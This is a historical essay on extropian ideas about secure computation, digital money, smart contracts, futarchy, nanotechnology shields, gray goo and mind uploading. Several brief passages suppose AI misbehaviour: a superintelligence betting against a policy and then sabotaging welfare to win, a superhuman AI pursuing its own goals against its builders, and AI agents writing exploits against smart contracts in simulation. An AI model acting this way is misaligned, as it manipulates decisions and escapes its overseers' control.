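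Three colleagues can work out their total salary without revealing what each of them earns. Each splits her salary into three random numbers that add up to it, some of them negative, keeps one and gives one to each colleague. Each then adds up the three numbers she holds and announces the sum. The three sums add up to the total salary, but she can learn nothing about any one colleague's pay from the numbers she received. In Szabo's example, a buyer enters a bid, a seller enters an asking price, and the shared program shows them whether the bid is higher.

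He listed three limits. The method was very slow, in some cases needing a network message for each arithmetic operation. It could not guarantee privacy, fairness and resistance to dropouts together when most participants were dishonest. The protocol would also do only what its instructions specified, so it could not replace an arbitrator who contributes insight or knowledge.

A dishonest upload could become the majority by copying itself. Some versions still protect each honest participant's secrets by letting any single party halt the calculation, but the dishonest majority can then prevent the honest participants from ever getting a result.

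### Money and penalties among strangers

Wei Dai, a programmer active in both circles, proposed a currency for May's anonymous traders and a way to enforce their contracts. Histories of Bitcoin usually begin with this proposal. According to *B-money (And BitTorrent)*, Dai announced it in November 1998, almost as an afterthought to a message about anonymous communication. In *b-money*, he wrote that "violence is impossible" in a crypto-anarchy because nobody can connect the participants to their names or locations.

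In his first version, every participant keeps a list of how much money each pseudonym owns. To pay someone, a person broadcasts a signed message and everyone updates their list. If the payer does not have the money, they ignore the message. People create new money by solving computing problems that have no other use, and receive an amount equal to what the computing cost.

Enforcement works through deposits. In Dai's sample contract, one party promises to deliver the solution to a problem by 1 January 2000, another promises to pay 100 units for it, and a third agrees to arbitrate. They also state the most each could owe for defaulting, which is 1,000, 200 and 500 units respectively. When all three have signed, everyone in the system moves each party's maximum from that party's account into a special account, for a total of 1,700 units. If any party has too little, the contract never takes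 effect.

If the deal goes well, the parties sign a message saying so and get their deposits back. If they disagree and the arbitrator cannot settle the dispute, each publishes a proposed penalty with arguments and evidence. Every participant in the system then decides for himself and changes his own list.

This is an ingenious way to enforce contracts, since nobody has to find the defaulter or take anything from him by force. But two honest people may judge the same dispute differently. The disputed money then belongs to one trader on the first person's list and to the other trader on the second's, and Dai's protocol has no step for reconciling the lists. The protocol also requires large deposits. The seller in the sample contract has to lock up 1,000 units to earn 100, so anyone without 1,000 units to deposit cannot make the contract.

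Dai thought his first version was impractical because it needed a broadcast channel that nobody could jam. In the second version, a smaller group of servers keeps the accounts. Each server puts down a deposit, which it can lose for misconduct, and publishes its records so that participants can check their balances and the total amount of money. In an appendix, Dai worried that computing gets cheaper quickly and "not always publicly". Someone with secret hardware could create money for far less than others believed it cost. A superintelligence that designed its own chips would have this advantage.

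### What code can and cannot prevent

Software works best against wrongs that consist only of changing a digital record. The more a wrong involves the physical world, the more the software depends on people or on something else that can use force.

| Wrong | What software can do | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Spending the same money twice | Refuse the second payment | The record keepers must agree on which payment came first |
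| Reading another program's data | Give no means of access | Someone may control the hardware or obtain access by persuasion |
| Failing to pay for a car | Disable the car | Someone must judge hardship and emergencies |
| Delivering bad work | Pay the victim from a deposit | Someone must judge the work, and the loss may exceed the deposit |
| Extorting a key from its owner | Require several keys held in different places | The attacker may reach several holders |
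| Killing people or destroying computers | Pay out insurance afterwards | The attack itself |

Szabo set aside attackers willing to sacrifice substantial resources, such as an army, because they seldom turn up in ordinary contracting. He also discussed the "rubber hose attack", in which someone forces the owner of an encrypted file to give up the key. As a defence, he suggested splitting the key among several people so that, for example, any three of five could open the file. This protects against a gang that can find only two of the keyholders.

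Dai's claim that violence is impossible holds only for people who exist purely as pseudonyms. Everyone else has a body, and even a pseudonymous program runs on a computer in some building. An attacker who doesn't know which building could still destroy all of them. May's scheme works only against an enemy that needs people alive and productive, such as a tax-collecting government.

### Smart contracts in use

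On 22 August 2008 Nakamoto (2008) wrote to Dai about a forthcoming paper that "expands on your ideas into a complete working system". The paper described Bitcoin, which began running in 2009. To resolve conflicting lists, Bitcoin's record keepers compete to solve computing problems, and everyone accepts the version of the ledger with the most computing work behind it. Because influence depends on computing work, nobody gains any by inventing pseudonyms, but someone with more computing power than all the others together can rewrite recent payments.

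Ethereum added general programs, which brought Szabo's smart contracts into wide use for lending, trading and holding money. The written terms of these contracts did not always match what people intended. In June 2016 an attacker used a programming error to drain about a third of the money from The DAO, an investment fund made up of contracts on Ethereum. Most of Ethereum's users then adopted new software that moved the money back. Those who thought the code should be final kept the old ledger running as a separate currency.

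Something similar happened in May 2025, when a thief exploited an arithmetic error to take more than $200 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain. The code alone would have let him keep it all, but the operators of Sui's computers froze most of the money by refusing to process transactions from his accounts, then voted to return it. Victims of theft will probably welcome such intervention, but it means that a committee of operators governs the system.

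Three months earlier, in February 2025, thieves had taken about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit without breaking any cipher. They tampered with the web page on which staff approved transfers, and the staff signed away control of a wallet, thinking they were making a routine payment. The signatures were valid, and the contract did what they authorised. The FBI blamed North Korea, which resembles the well-funded attacker that Szabo had left out of his analysis.

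Software can now look for such weaknesses too. In December 2025 Anthropic reported that AI agents had written working attacks, in simulation, on contracts that thieves had robbed only after the models' training data ended. The simulated thefts totaled $4.6 million. Szabo's comparison between the money in the till and the cost of breaking in therefore has to allow for attacks getting cheaper every year. A contract that nobody can alter is also hard to repair.

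### Betting on ideas

People who agree on the rules may still disagree about what would happen if they built or banned a nanotechnology laboratory. Hanson's betting markets address such disagreements, which locks and deposits do not. In *Could Gambling Save Science*, Hanson (1990) complained that academic institutions tend to reward researchers for being popular instead of right, and proposed that scientists bet on disputed claims. In *Idea futures*, Hanson (1992) presented the plan to readers of *Extropy*, who wanted to know whether cryonics would work and when nanotechnology would arrive.

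Suppose a coupon pays $1 if doctors revive a frozen patient by 2100, and nothing otherwise. If it sells for 10 cents, the price implies a chance of about 10%. Someone who believes the chance is 30% can expect to gain 20 cents on each coupon, leaving aside the long wait for the money, and her purchases will push the price up. Someone who praises cryonics in public but won't buy at 10 cents casts some doubt on his sincerity. On his web page *Idea Futures*, Hanson recommends treating the current odds as the best available expert consensus, and suggests that anyone who wants an answer to a question can subsidise a market on it.

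A betting market gathers some of the scattered knowledge that Max More thought central planners could never have, without asking anyone to write it down. It also needs a judge to decide eventually whether the claim came true. Bets on human extinction have an even bigger problem, because nobody would be left to collect the winnings.

### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

Hanson moved from forecasts to decisions in a 1999 article on "decision markets". In *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, Hanson (2000) then proposed a form of government he called futarchy. Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare and oversee its measurement afterwards. Speculators would bet on how each proposed policy would affect that measure, and the government would adopt a policy when market prices clearly showed that speculators expected it to raise welfare.

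Hanson's *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* bases its case on three assumptions: that democracies fail largely because they do not gather the information people have, that it is not very hard to tell rich, happy countries from poor, miserable ones, and that betting markets are the best way known to gather information.

Suppose the welfare measure runs from 0 to 1, and someone proposes a new policy. The exchange opens two markets. A share in the "adopted" market eventually pays the measured welfare in dollars if the government adopts the policy. A share in the "rejected" market does the same if the government rejects it. Once the government decides, the exchange cancels all trades in the market for the other outcome and refunds the traders.

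One trader buys 100 "adopted" shares at $0.62 for $62, and another buys 100 "rejected" shares at $0.55 for $55. Prices are the same at the deadline. These prices imply that the policy would raise welfare by 0.07, so the government adopts it. The second trader gets her $55 back. The first must wait until the agencies measure welfare. If they find 0.66, he receives $66 and gains $4. If they find 0.58, he receives $58 and loses $4.

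The refund lets traders forecast the effect of a policy without having to forecast whether it will pass. For someone who buys an "adopted" share at price *p*, the calculation is:

Expected profit = (chance of adoption) × (expected welfare if adopted − *p*).

A lower chance of adoption reduces the expected profit but never turns a good purchase into a bad one. Without the refund, a share would pay nothing on rejection and would be worth only $0.31 if the chance of adoption were 50%. A low price could then mean either a bad policy or an unlikely one. The drawback of the refund is that nobody finds out whether 0.55 was right, because the government did not reject the policy.

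### Who defines welfare

Hanson leaves the choice of values to democracy. He said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that he would keep the present way of aggregating values and replace only the way governments gather information. One copy of *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* proposes that several agencies measure welfare, with enough independence that changes elsewhere would not distort their figures. It also proposes that courts be able to strike down some changes to the definition of welfare. Hanson wants that definition to concern outcomes, so that politicians cannot use it to enact their favourite policies.

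These precautions guard against corruption better than against omissions from the measure. If the measure counts income and lifespan but not privacy, traders have no reason to care about privacy, and a policy that gives up a great deal of privacy for a little more income will win. Legislators today can vote against such a policy once they notice the problem, but under futarchy they would have to change the measure. The definition of welfare must also specify who counts. If each copy of an upload adds to national welfare, the markets may favor making as many contented copies as the hardware allows.

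In *Response to Suri Re Futarchy*, Hanson answers a critic's ten objections by saying that five of them describe problems any system of policymaking faces, such as acting under uncertainty and weighing many values over decades. This is a fair answer to someone who compares futarchy with perfection. It is weaker against the complaint about omitted values, because a system that pursues a numerical measure more efficiently also does more damage when that measure is wrong.

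### Manipulation, and bets that change the outcome

A rich opponent of the policy could try to buy the "rejected" price up from $0.55 to $0.63. Hanson replies that the opponent would overpay for his shares and that better-informed traders would profit by selling to him. Those profits should attract more informed traders, so a known manipulator may even make the price more accurate. In 2006 Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter reported on a laboratory market in which they paid some traders to push the price up. The other traders adjusted for this, and the prices were no less accurate.

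The refund complicates the reply. Suppose the policy is bad, and informed traders have priced "adopted" shares at $0.50 and "rejected" shares at $0.55. Its promoter sells "rejected" shares until their price falls to $0.49. If he succeeds, the government adopts the policy and the exchange cancels his sales, so he loses only the use of his money for a while. The informed traders can buy from him and will gain if they restore the price. He therefore succeeds if he can tie up more money than they can, or if they aren't paying attention when the market closes.

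Hanson's reply also assumes that traders only predict welfare. A trader with enough power can bet that welfare will fall and then make it fall. Human sabotage on that scale is rare and risky, but a superintelligence might find it easy. It would also grow rich honestly, because it would be the best forecaster in every market. Its bets would improve the decisions as long as it preferred winning money to getting the policies it wanted.

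### When correlation passes for cause

The "adopted" price measures the welfare traders expect if the government adopts a policy, but the government needs to know what welfare adopting it would produce. The two can differ a great deal when the decision itself reveals information.

Suppose officials are considering a flood barrier and use the markets only as advice. In a stormy year, welfare will be 0.50 with the barrier and 0.40 without it. In a calm year, it will be 0.68 with the barrier and 0.70 without it. The officials have a secret weather forecast and will build the barrier only if storms are coming. Traders know this, so they price welfare at $0.50 if the barrier is adopted, since adoption means storms, and at $0.70 if it is rejected, since rejection means calm. The prices make the barrier seem to lower welfare by 0.20, but it would raise welfare by 0.10 in stormy years, the only years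 when officials would build it.

Under futarchy proper the officials would have no say, since policy would be chosen by market prices. That removes most of the problem but perhaps not all, because whatever pushes a price up at the last moment may itself be news about the weather. Hanson suggests letting officials and other insiders trade, so that both prices already reflect what they know. He has also suggested deciding a small share of cases by lottery, since a random choice carries no information about the weather. The lottery will sometimes impose a policy that everyone expects to do harm, which is a serious drawback if the policy concerns something like self-replicating machines.

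Hanson (2013) also argues, in *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?*, that economists who already recommend policies because statistical regressions suggest they will raise GDP should accept similar advice from markets. Economists using regressions can also mistake correlation for cause, so this argument shows only that futarchy may be no worse than present practice. The paper addresses thirty-three design issues. An earlier version had twenty-six, according to *Idea Futures Publications*.

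### Prediction markets and futarchy in use

Hanson, in *Robin Hanson's Non-Academic Publications With Abstracts*, credits a group of programmers, engineers and scientists in Calgary with turning idea futures into a working website by 1995. List members later held up Marc Stiegler's 1999 novel *Earthweb*, in which such markets help to defend the planet, as an alternative to rule by a single AI. The American defence research agency DARPA funded a programme called FutureMAP, but dropped the programme's market on Middle Eastern politics in July 2003 after senators accused the agency of taking bets on terrorism.

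Large public betting markets came later, some of them on blockchains, and judging the outcome has proved a weak point. In March 2025, bettors on Polymarket had staked about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. No agreement existed when the market closed. Polymarket leaves disputed outcomes to a vote among holders of a separate digital token, and one holder with a large share of the votes helped settle the question as "yes". The software worked as designed and paid out on this false answer, and Polymarket refused to give refunds.

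No country has adopted futarchy, but some blockchain organisations use it. MetaDAO, on the Solana blockchain, has decided proposals through conditional markets since late 2023, and in 2025 it began helping new projects raise money under the same rules. The markets forecast the price of the organisation's own token, and a proposal passes if the average price forecast if it passes is sufficiently higher than the price forecast if it fails. This avoids disputes over how to measure welfare, since people who hold a token generally want it to gain value. MetaDAO's use of futarchy is therefore little evidence of how voters with conflicting values would agree on a measure.

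Optimism, an organisation that runs another blockchain network, tested futarchy in 2025 as a way to award grants. Forecasters predicted which projects would attract the most deposits, and the projects with the best forecasts received grants. A conventional council made its own choices for comparison. The forecasters used play money, which removes the penalty for error that Hanson's argument relies on, and they greatly overestimated how much the winning projects would grow.

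## Policing self-replicating machines, 1986 to 2000

Smart contracts and betting markets cannot stop a machine that takes apart the computers they run on. In 1986, two years before the first issue of *Extropy*, K. Eric Drexler proposed a physical defence in which machines would guard against other machines. He left open who would instruct the guard machines and whether anyone should be able to change those instructions later. The extropians argued about his proposal through the 1990s.

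### Drexler's shields

Drexler's *Engines of Creation* described assemblers, programmable machines of molecular size that could build a great range of products, including more assemblers. Drexler warned that self-replicating artificial plants with leaves no more efficient than solar cells might crowd out real plants and cover the land with inedible foliage. Tough artificial bacteria that could eat anything might spread like pollen and turn the biosphere to dust within days. He also feared that a state whose machines did all the work might no longer need its people.

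Drexler thought a ban on research would fail. A country that stopped its own research would leave the lead to others, and a worldwide ban would require either conquest or a treaty that nobody could verify. He preferred to contain the research in sealed laboratories, where a scientist could build anything but could get nothing out except information.

*Unbounding the Future*, a 1991 book by Drexler, Christine Peterson and Gayle Pergamit of the Foresight Institute, which promotes preparation for nanotechnology, explains why such a seal might hold. To a device a thousandth of a millimetre across, a wall one centimetre thick is like one several kilometres thick to a person, and a spark of static electricity would incinerate the device. A researcher in Texas could run her experiments by remote control in a laboratory in Maine. The laboratory would keep her results with the secrecy of a Swiss bank,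 but it would have to assure regulators that only information left the building.

Outside the laboratories, "limited assemblers" would make approved products but could not copy themselves. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle argued in the same book that non-replicating machines need only ordinary laws. The book recommends loose rules, because strict ones would drive researchers underground. But information could leave a sealed laboratory freely, including the design of a dangerous replicator. The scheme is safe only while nobody outside has an unrestricted assembler that could build one.

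Drexler expected that somebody would eventually get a dangerous replicator, so he proposed active shields, automated defences that would find and disable such machines much as white blood cells deal with bacteria. Because the designers would have to anticipate intelligent enemies, he suggested that they run both sides of an arms race in the laboratory until the defence won reliably.

The shield had to be in place before the threat appeared, because a replicator would leave no time to design it afterwards. It also had to stop every possible design, since an attacker needs only one that works. *Unbounding the Future* calls protective systems by far the greatest challenge it discusses, and says that the chief purpose of regulation is to allow time to build them.

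Because the plan's shields require assemblers, the first group to have assemblers would for a while face no shield but its own. Drexler hoped that cooperating democracies would develop assemblers first, with a comfortable lead. During that time, everyone else's safety would depend on the democracies' good behaviour.

Many scientists doubted that any of these machines were possible. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy lists the physicist Richard Jones, the chemist Richard Smalley and the Royal Society among Drexler's critics, and reports Drexler's reply that they had misunderstood his work. Nobody has yet built the kind of assembler he described.

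### Blue goo and nanarchy

In July 1997 Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist who kept a glossary of the movement's vocabulary, answered a question on the Extropians list about the colours of goo by posting his entries. He defined blue goo as nanomachines that protect against gray goo and other destructive nanomachines, "possibly even used for law-enforcement (nanarchy)". Green goo would sterilise people, and khaki goo was military. Golden goo would be machines built to filter gold from seawater that ended up as uncontrollable heaps. Red goo was destructive nanotechnology released on purpose. Sandberg worried more about golden and red goo than about gray goo, which he thought unlikely because replicators would run short of energy and certain elements.

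Nanarchy is "automatic law-enforcement by nanomachines or robots, without any human control", according to Nanotechnology Now's *Nanotechnology Glossary N*, which credits the definition to Mark S. Miller but does not date it. The glossary's entry for "nanarchist", credited to Eli Brandt and dated October 1991, describes someone who evades government control to use nanotechnology, which is almost the opposite. The *Lexicon of Terms*, a later copy of a transhumanist glossary, credits "blue goo" to Alan Lovejoy, also without a date.

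Sandberg's post therefore shows only that both terms were in use by July 1997. According to an August 2001 list post, *Extropy* had published an article about nanarchy that covered much of the later argument over Yudkowsky's Sysop. If the article appeared in one of the printed issues, the word "nanarchy" dates from 1996 or earlier.

### Who commands the guards

Guard machines could work in at least three ways, which differ in how much power they give whoever controls them. A passive shield acts only when something attacks the person or place it protects. Police machines look for threats on the orders of human officials. Under nanarchy, the machines also look for threats, but they follow rules that no human can change.

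List members did not always distinguish personal defenses from Drexler's active shields, which were supposed to hunt down replicators anywhere. In August 1999 Robert Bradbury, who warned that he had not read Drexler's book in a while, explained active shields to a newcomer by comparing them to an airbag and to a soft fabric that becomes as strong as steel when something sharp presses on it. Both examples protect one person from an attack that has already arrived.

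| Design | Who writes the rules | How people correct an error | What stops capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive shield | The owner or the maker | The owner adjusts it or switches it off | Separate shields, unless many run the same software |
| Police machines under human command | A government or an alliance | Officials change the orders | Courts, elections and divided control |
| Enforcement that no human can alter | The original programmers | Nobody can, unless the programmers foresaw the error | Fixed rules, unless the programmers wrote them for their own benefit |

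The passive shield suits libertarians best, since it gives nobody power over anyone else. But it protects only those who have one, and forests and oceans have no owner to buy one for them. In August 2001 Bradbury argued on the list that people were already at war with microbes, which he called natural nanomachines, and that their immune systems usually won without constant attention. Brian Atkins asked how he was supposed to come up with an effective immune system against nanotechnology. Atkins had the stronger argument, because microbes cannot study an immune system's design before they attack it.

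Police machines cover everyone, so their mistakes can affect anyone. If they inspect a trillion harmless particles a day and wrongly identify one in a billion as dangerous, they will destroy a thousand harmless things a day, perhaps including parts of somebody's medical implant. Officials who can change the machines' orders can fix this within days, but they can also add their political opponents to the list of threats.

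Nanarchy removes the officials, which would suit an extropian who feared governments more than programming errors, but the error in the example would then be permanent. *Nanarchy* (2001), a longer definition under Miller's name on the science-fiction world-building site Orion's Arm, offers a compromise. Its machines stop anyone from changing their programming "outside of allowed channels". People could correct errors through an allowed channel, but anyone who seized it would also control the police. The designers could require several keyholders to agree, as Szabo suggested for encrypted files, which would make the channel harder to seize but also slow urgent corrections.

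Both stronger designs put enormous numbers of machines into the environment, which their builders would probably make by replication. A fault in these machines could therefore cause the disaster they were meant to prevent. In an essay for Nanotechnology Now (2004), the novelist John Robert Marlow called active shields "seemingly suicidal". He proposed an alternative, the "superswarm", but admitted that it was insane in its own way. He thought colonising other worlds was the surest way to survive.

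### The argument over a ban, January 1997

Bostrom (1997), then a doctoral student in London, raised the subject on the Extropians list on 6 January in *POLITICS: Avoiding nuclear anarchy*. He began with a book by Harvard researchers who considered nuclear proliferation the greatest threat to American security, particularly the leakage of plutonium and uranium from the former Soviet Union. He then turned to biological weapons and nanotechnology. In a passage that Finney quoted in his reply, Bostrom wrote that such problems seemed to call for solutions that clashed with the libertarian views of many on the list. He thought a reformed and stronger United Nations might be the best body to supervise very dangerous technologies, though he knew that mentioning it would make some readers want to throw up.

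Mark Grant (1997) replied the same day, arguing that using force against a technology gives people a "false sense of security", so that they neglect realistic defences. He thought a world where everybody had to prepare for nanotechnology would be safer than one where it was illegal and a small group of fanatics developed it anyway.

On 8 January Bostrom called this "a little too defeatist". He suggested telling people about the dangers directly, and argued that even a ban that eventually failed would give them time to work out what could go wrong. Drexler gave a similar reason for regulation. Bostrom added that he did not necessarily want to stop everyone from using dangerous technologies, only those who were not responsible and careful enough.

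Grant replied that this made matters worse, because governments would decide who was responsible. Another member, John Clark, had pointed out that governments had killed far more people that century, usually their own citizens, than private murderers had. Grant compared Bostrom's proposal to the American government's case for banning secure encryption. He argued that both take away citizens' defences and strengthen the state. He asked whether the Russian government should have nanotechnology and the Chechens should not. Russia could not use nuclear weapons on cities it wanted to keep, but a targeted nanotechnological attack could kill the rebels and leave the cities standing. He also asked who had an army large enough to enforce the ban on Russia.

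Bostrom answered on 16 January that he would not permit governments that waged aggressive war to use nanotechnology with military applications. He accepted that this would exclude many governments, though he saw some improvement among Western democracies. His answer addresses who deserves permission but leaves Grant's question about Russia open, because a government that can ignore a refusal does not need permission.

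Grant's comparison with encryption also has a weakness, because a citizen can use an unrestricted assembler to kill everyone as well as to protect herself, while encrypting her letters doesn't endanger her neighbours. His argument works for nanotechnology only if widespread ownership helps defenders more than attackers, which he assumed but did not show.

Finney wanted a free world, but he also wrote, "I don't want my kids melting down into gray goo." Bostrom took this as support for a compromise and said he cared more about reducing that risk than about absolute freedom. Finney also found the usual reassurances about nanotechnology unpersuasive and wondered whether someone was deliberately playing down the fears to protect research funding. Hara Ra, another member, reported hearing people connected with the Foresight Institute say at extropian parties that it was important to present nanotechnology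 positively and avoid the "gooey scenarios". Bostrom called this a "dangerous strategy". Hara Ra's report is hearsay, however, and the institute's founders had published their warnings in two books.

### Could a free society last?

Yudkowsky rejected Grant and Bostrom's shared assumption that a society with nanotechnology would last long enough for its laws to matter. In a June 1999 discussion of libertarian migration, he told the list, under a signature that still included the words "Voting for Libertarians", that a free nanotechnological society is "dynamically unstable". He argued that any research laboratory in it could make either military goo or a computer far more intelligent than a human. He saw only two stable states, death and the Singularity, and expected society to reach one of them before legal questions mattered.

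He also thought that shields and weapons were a side issue, because intelligence was the only weapon that counted. Neanderthals with machine guns, he wrote, could not have held off Cro-Magnons with clubs, because the Cro-Magnons would soon have had better weapons. He made an exception for a war too fast and deadly to allow research. He thought a side that built a superhuman AI would not win, because the AI would soon pursue its own goals.

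Yudkowsky gave no figures, but a simple calculation shows how the risk grows with the number of laboratories. If each suitably equipped laboratory had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of releasing something that could kill everyone, the chance of at least one release in a year would be about 0.1% with ten laboratories and 63% with 10,000. There would be many more laboratories under Grant's policy than under Bostrom's.

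Grant could reply that a release need not succeed. If widespread defences stop all but one in a thousand releases, the annual risk with 10,000 laboratories falls back to about 0.1%. Even so, a constant risk of 0.1% a year means a 63% chance of at least one successful release over a thousand years. For a free society to be stable in Yudkowsky's sense, its defences would have to keep improving faster than the means of attack.

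Yudkowsky's two stable states leave out a society with guards strong enough to stop every laboratory. A society under a working nanarchy would fit that description, as would one under the Sysop he soon proposed.

### How fast gray goo could spread

The first quantitative study of gray goo appeared in April 2000, the same month *Wired* published Joy's (2000) essay urging humanity to relinquish nanotechnology and other dangerous research. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Robert Freitas (2000), a researcher at the nanotechnology firm Zyvex, calculated how fast replicators could consume all life on Earth and whether anyone would notice in time. He called the danger "ecophagy", the eating of the environment. He thought such machines very unlikely to arise by accident, because they would have to digest every kind of living matter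 and would be extremely hard to design.

Freitas put the mass of all living things at about five trillion tonnes, nearly a quarter of it carbon. A minimal replicator might contain 70 million atoms and copy itself in 100 seconds. The descendants of one replicator would use up that carbon in about 7,600 seconds, or just over two hours, if nothing slowed them down.

Self-replicating machines drifting on the wind from one place would need about a month to cover the globe, although an attacker who released them at a million evenly spaced sites could cut this to 40 minutes. A shortage of sulfur might also make copying up to 41 times slower, because known designs used much more of it than living things contain. A better design could reduce that problem.

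Freitas found heat to be a stricter limit. Building a kilogram of replicators by foreseeable methods would release about 100 megajoules. The Earth gets rid of heat by radiating it into space, and it radiates more as it warms. For the last doubling, in which the replicators consume the remaining half of the biosphere, his formula amounts to:

Time needed = heat released ÷ (heat the Earth radiates per second − sunlight it absorbs per second).

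The last doubling would release about 5 × 10²³ joules. If the Earth warmed by 4°C, it would radiate about 10¹⁶ watts more than it absorbed from the Sun. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 20 months. Replicators that worked faster would make the planet hotter, as Freitas's results show once converted to more familiar units:

| Average surface temperature | Last doubling at 100 MJ/kg | Last doubling at 0.1 MJ/kg |
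|---|---|---|
| 12°C (4°C of warming in his model) | 20 months | 14 hours |
| 27°C | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 47°C | 6 to 7 weeks | about 1 hour |
| 100°C | 12 days | 17 minutes |

An attacker therefore has to choose between speed and secrecy. Going extremely slowly doesn't work either, because plants grow back. Freitas estimated that replicators would have to remove between 0.4% and 10% of the world's biomass every year to outpace regrowth. He also considered replicators that fed on carbon at the bottom of the sea. Instruments of the time could detect their heat once they weighed about 20,000 tonnes worldwide, before they had consumed a billionth of the carbon in the ocean.

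The right-hand column shows how much the results depend on the figure of 100 megajoules. Drexler had suggested that nearly reversible chemistry might need only a thousandth as much energy. Replicators using it could complete the last doubling in 14 hours with 4°C of warming. Freitas knew of no design that could do this, and he pointed out that photosynthesis, after billions of years of evolution, still uses about 38 megajoules for each kilogram of carbon it fixes.

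Global warming would also be a late sign of an outbreak. In Freitas's example with a limit of 27°C, heat starts to slow the replicators when they weigh about 50 million tonnes, or 0.001% of the biosphere. By his growth formula, a single replicator's descendants could reach that mass in under two hours if they could spread fast enough. They would then need about seven more months to consume the biosphere. Defenders would still have time to act, but they would do much better to look for small hot spots than to wait for the average temperature to rise.

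Freitas recommended that satellites watch the Earth's surface continuously in infrared. He also called for a research programme on defences and an immediate international moratorium on building artificial life in non-biological hardware, by which he meant machines that forage and replicate on their own. According to Edge's *A rejoinder*, the officials in charge of President Clinton's nanotechnology initiative received his paper.

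His results partly support both sides of the 1997 argument. He expected adequate defences to need nanotechnology as sophisticated as the attacker's, so under a complete ban people could see the danger but not stop it, much as Grant had feared. But private citizens are unlikely to maintain a worldwide satellite watch, and a moratorium needs an enforcer, such as Bostrom's strengthened United Nations.

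### The Foresight guidelines

The Foresight Institute tried to reduce the danger without creating a new authority. In February 1999 it held a workshop in Monterey, California, with its sister organisation, the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, to draft safety guidelines for nanotechnology developers. A revised version followed in June 2000. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, trace such safeguards to *Engines of Creation* and a later list of regulatory measures by David Forrest.

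The central rule is that artificial replicators must not be able to replicate in a natural, uncontrolled environment. The guidelines suggest several ways to ensure this:

- A replicator could depend on an artificial fuel or "vitamin" that does not exist in nature, so that it would starve if it escaped.
- It could carry no blueprint of itself and wait for instructions by broadcast, so that its operators could stop it by switching off the transmitter.
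- If it did carry a blueprint, encryption could turn any copying error into nonsense, so that mutants would fail instead of evolving.
- It could have an expiry date and keep a record of its copies.

These measures need neither police machines nor worldwide surveillance, and they place fairly little burden on an honest developer. They would probably work well against golden goo, where a useful machine gets out of control, but they offer no protection against red goo, because an attacker would leave them out. Under the guidelines, developers would share advanced capabilities only with responsible parties who had agreed to the same rules. That restriction would delay an attacker only until he developed the capabilities himself.

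The guidelines suggested insurance discounts to encourage compliance, an approach similar to Tom Bell's plan to let legal insurers discipline their clients. The discounts were a mild incentive and could influence only firms that wanted insurance. In *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy* (2003), the law professor Glenn Reynolds considered the guidelines alongside the early regulation of biotechnology and warned that overregulation can produce underregulation. Biotechnologists had also begun with voluntary restraint, at the Asilomar conference of 1975. But from 1976 the National Institutes of Health made safety rules a condition of its grants, so a laboratory that ignored them could lose its funding, whereas the Foresight Institute had no comparable grants to withhold.

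## One ruling agency or many competing powers, 1994 to 2006

The Foresight guidelines relied on developers to restrain themselves, but a developer who spends money on safety may lose business to one who does not. Robin Hanson worked out how far this competitive pressure might go once people could copy minds and settle other stars. Nick Bostrom started from similar premises and argued that only a single authority at the highest level, which he called a singleton, could contain it.

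### Copies who work for less

In *If Uploads Come First*, published in *Extropy*, Hanson (1994) described what to expect if engineers learned to copy brains before they understood intelligence well enough to program it. He thanked David Friedman, Tim May, Mark Miller and others for earlier discussions, many of them on the Extropians list, so the article provides some record of what was discussed in the years missing from the list's public archive.

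His main example is an upload who works as a contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her, and she agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living. The copy needs no childhood or law school. It can borrow the price of its computer and repay the loan out of its wages. If enough uploads reason this way, they will keep making copies, and the wage for contract lawyers will keep falling, until:

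Wage = yearly cost of a copy's computer + lowest income that willing uploads will accept for a copy.

Suppose human lawyers earn $100,000 a year and the computer for a copy of an upload costs $15,000 a year, including the loan. Most uploads want a copy to have at least $40,000 a year to live on, so they stop copying themselves when the wage falls to $55,000. A few would accept $5,000. Their copies take over the work, and the wage falls to $20,000. If computers later cost only $5,000 a year, the wage falls to $10,000. If only one upload were willing to live on $5,000, she could keep the wage up by limiting her copies, as a monopolist would, but several rivals would find it hard to agree on this.

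Hanson accepted that few people today would work for so little, but he expected copying to change what the typical worker wanted. Investors would look for capable people who valued life even when it was hard, because they would be the most likely to repay their loans, and their copies would inherit their values almost exactly. He expected selection to favour lineages that spent money only where this raised their long-term earnings, and uploads who did not much mind making a copy that would probably go broke and lose its computer. It would not favour the poorest uploads, or those who copied themselves for its own sake, because they would run out of money.

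Hanson still welcomed the change, because total wealth would grow and people who owned part of it could stop working. How well a person fared would depend heavily on what they owned. Suppose a household earns $50,000 in wages and $10,000 from investments. If its wages fall to $10,000 and its investment income rises tenfold, its total income rises from $60,000 to $110,000. A household with the same wages and no investments sees its income fall from $50,000 to $10,000. Hanson advised readers to diversify their assets before uploading arrived, but this advice is little help to people without assets.

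The order in which technologies arrive also matters. In July 2000, Robert Bradbury objected that early uploads would have to compete with augmented humans. Hanson (2000) defended his premise that uploads would become profitable before strong AI, while human labour was still valuable. AI has since advanced much further than uploading. Cheap copies of an AI could push wages down as cheap copies of uploads would, perhaps further, since nobody would have to persuade the AI that a copy's life was worth living.

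### Why Hanson opposed a ban

Hanson expected voters to demand a ban on uploading or copying. He argued that without a world government, some country would develop uploads anyway, and that even under one, people might copy themselves in secret and hide the copies with encryption. He also argued that delay would make the change more abrupt and less equal. Computers would keep getting cheaper, so billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill nearly every job before anyone else could compete. He therefore preferred to speed up research on uploading.

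If politicians had to act, Hanson wanted them to tax uploads and compensate the people who lost out. He doubted that they would do even this, because governments often fail to find deals that benefit everyone. He also warned against very heavy taxes and against treating uploads as property, since segregated and exploited groups tend to revolt. He wrote that short people do not kill all the tall people, because blond people might be killed next and some of their best friends are tall.

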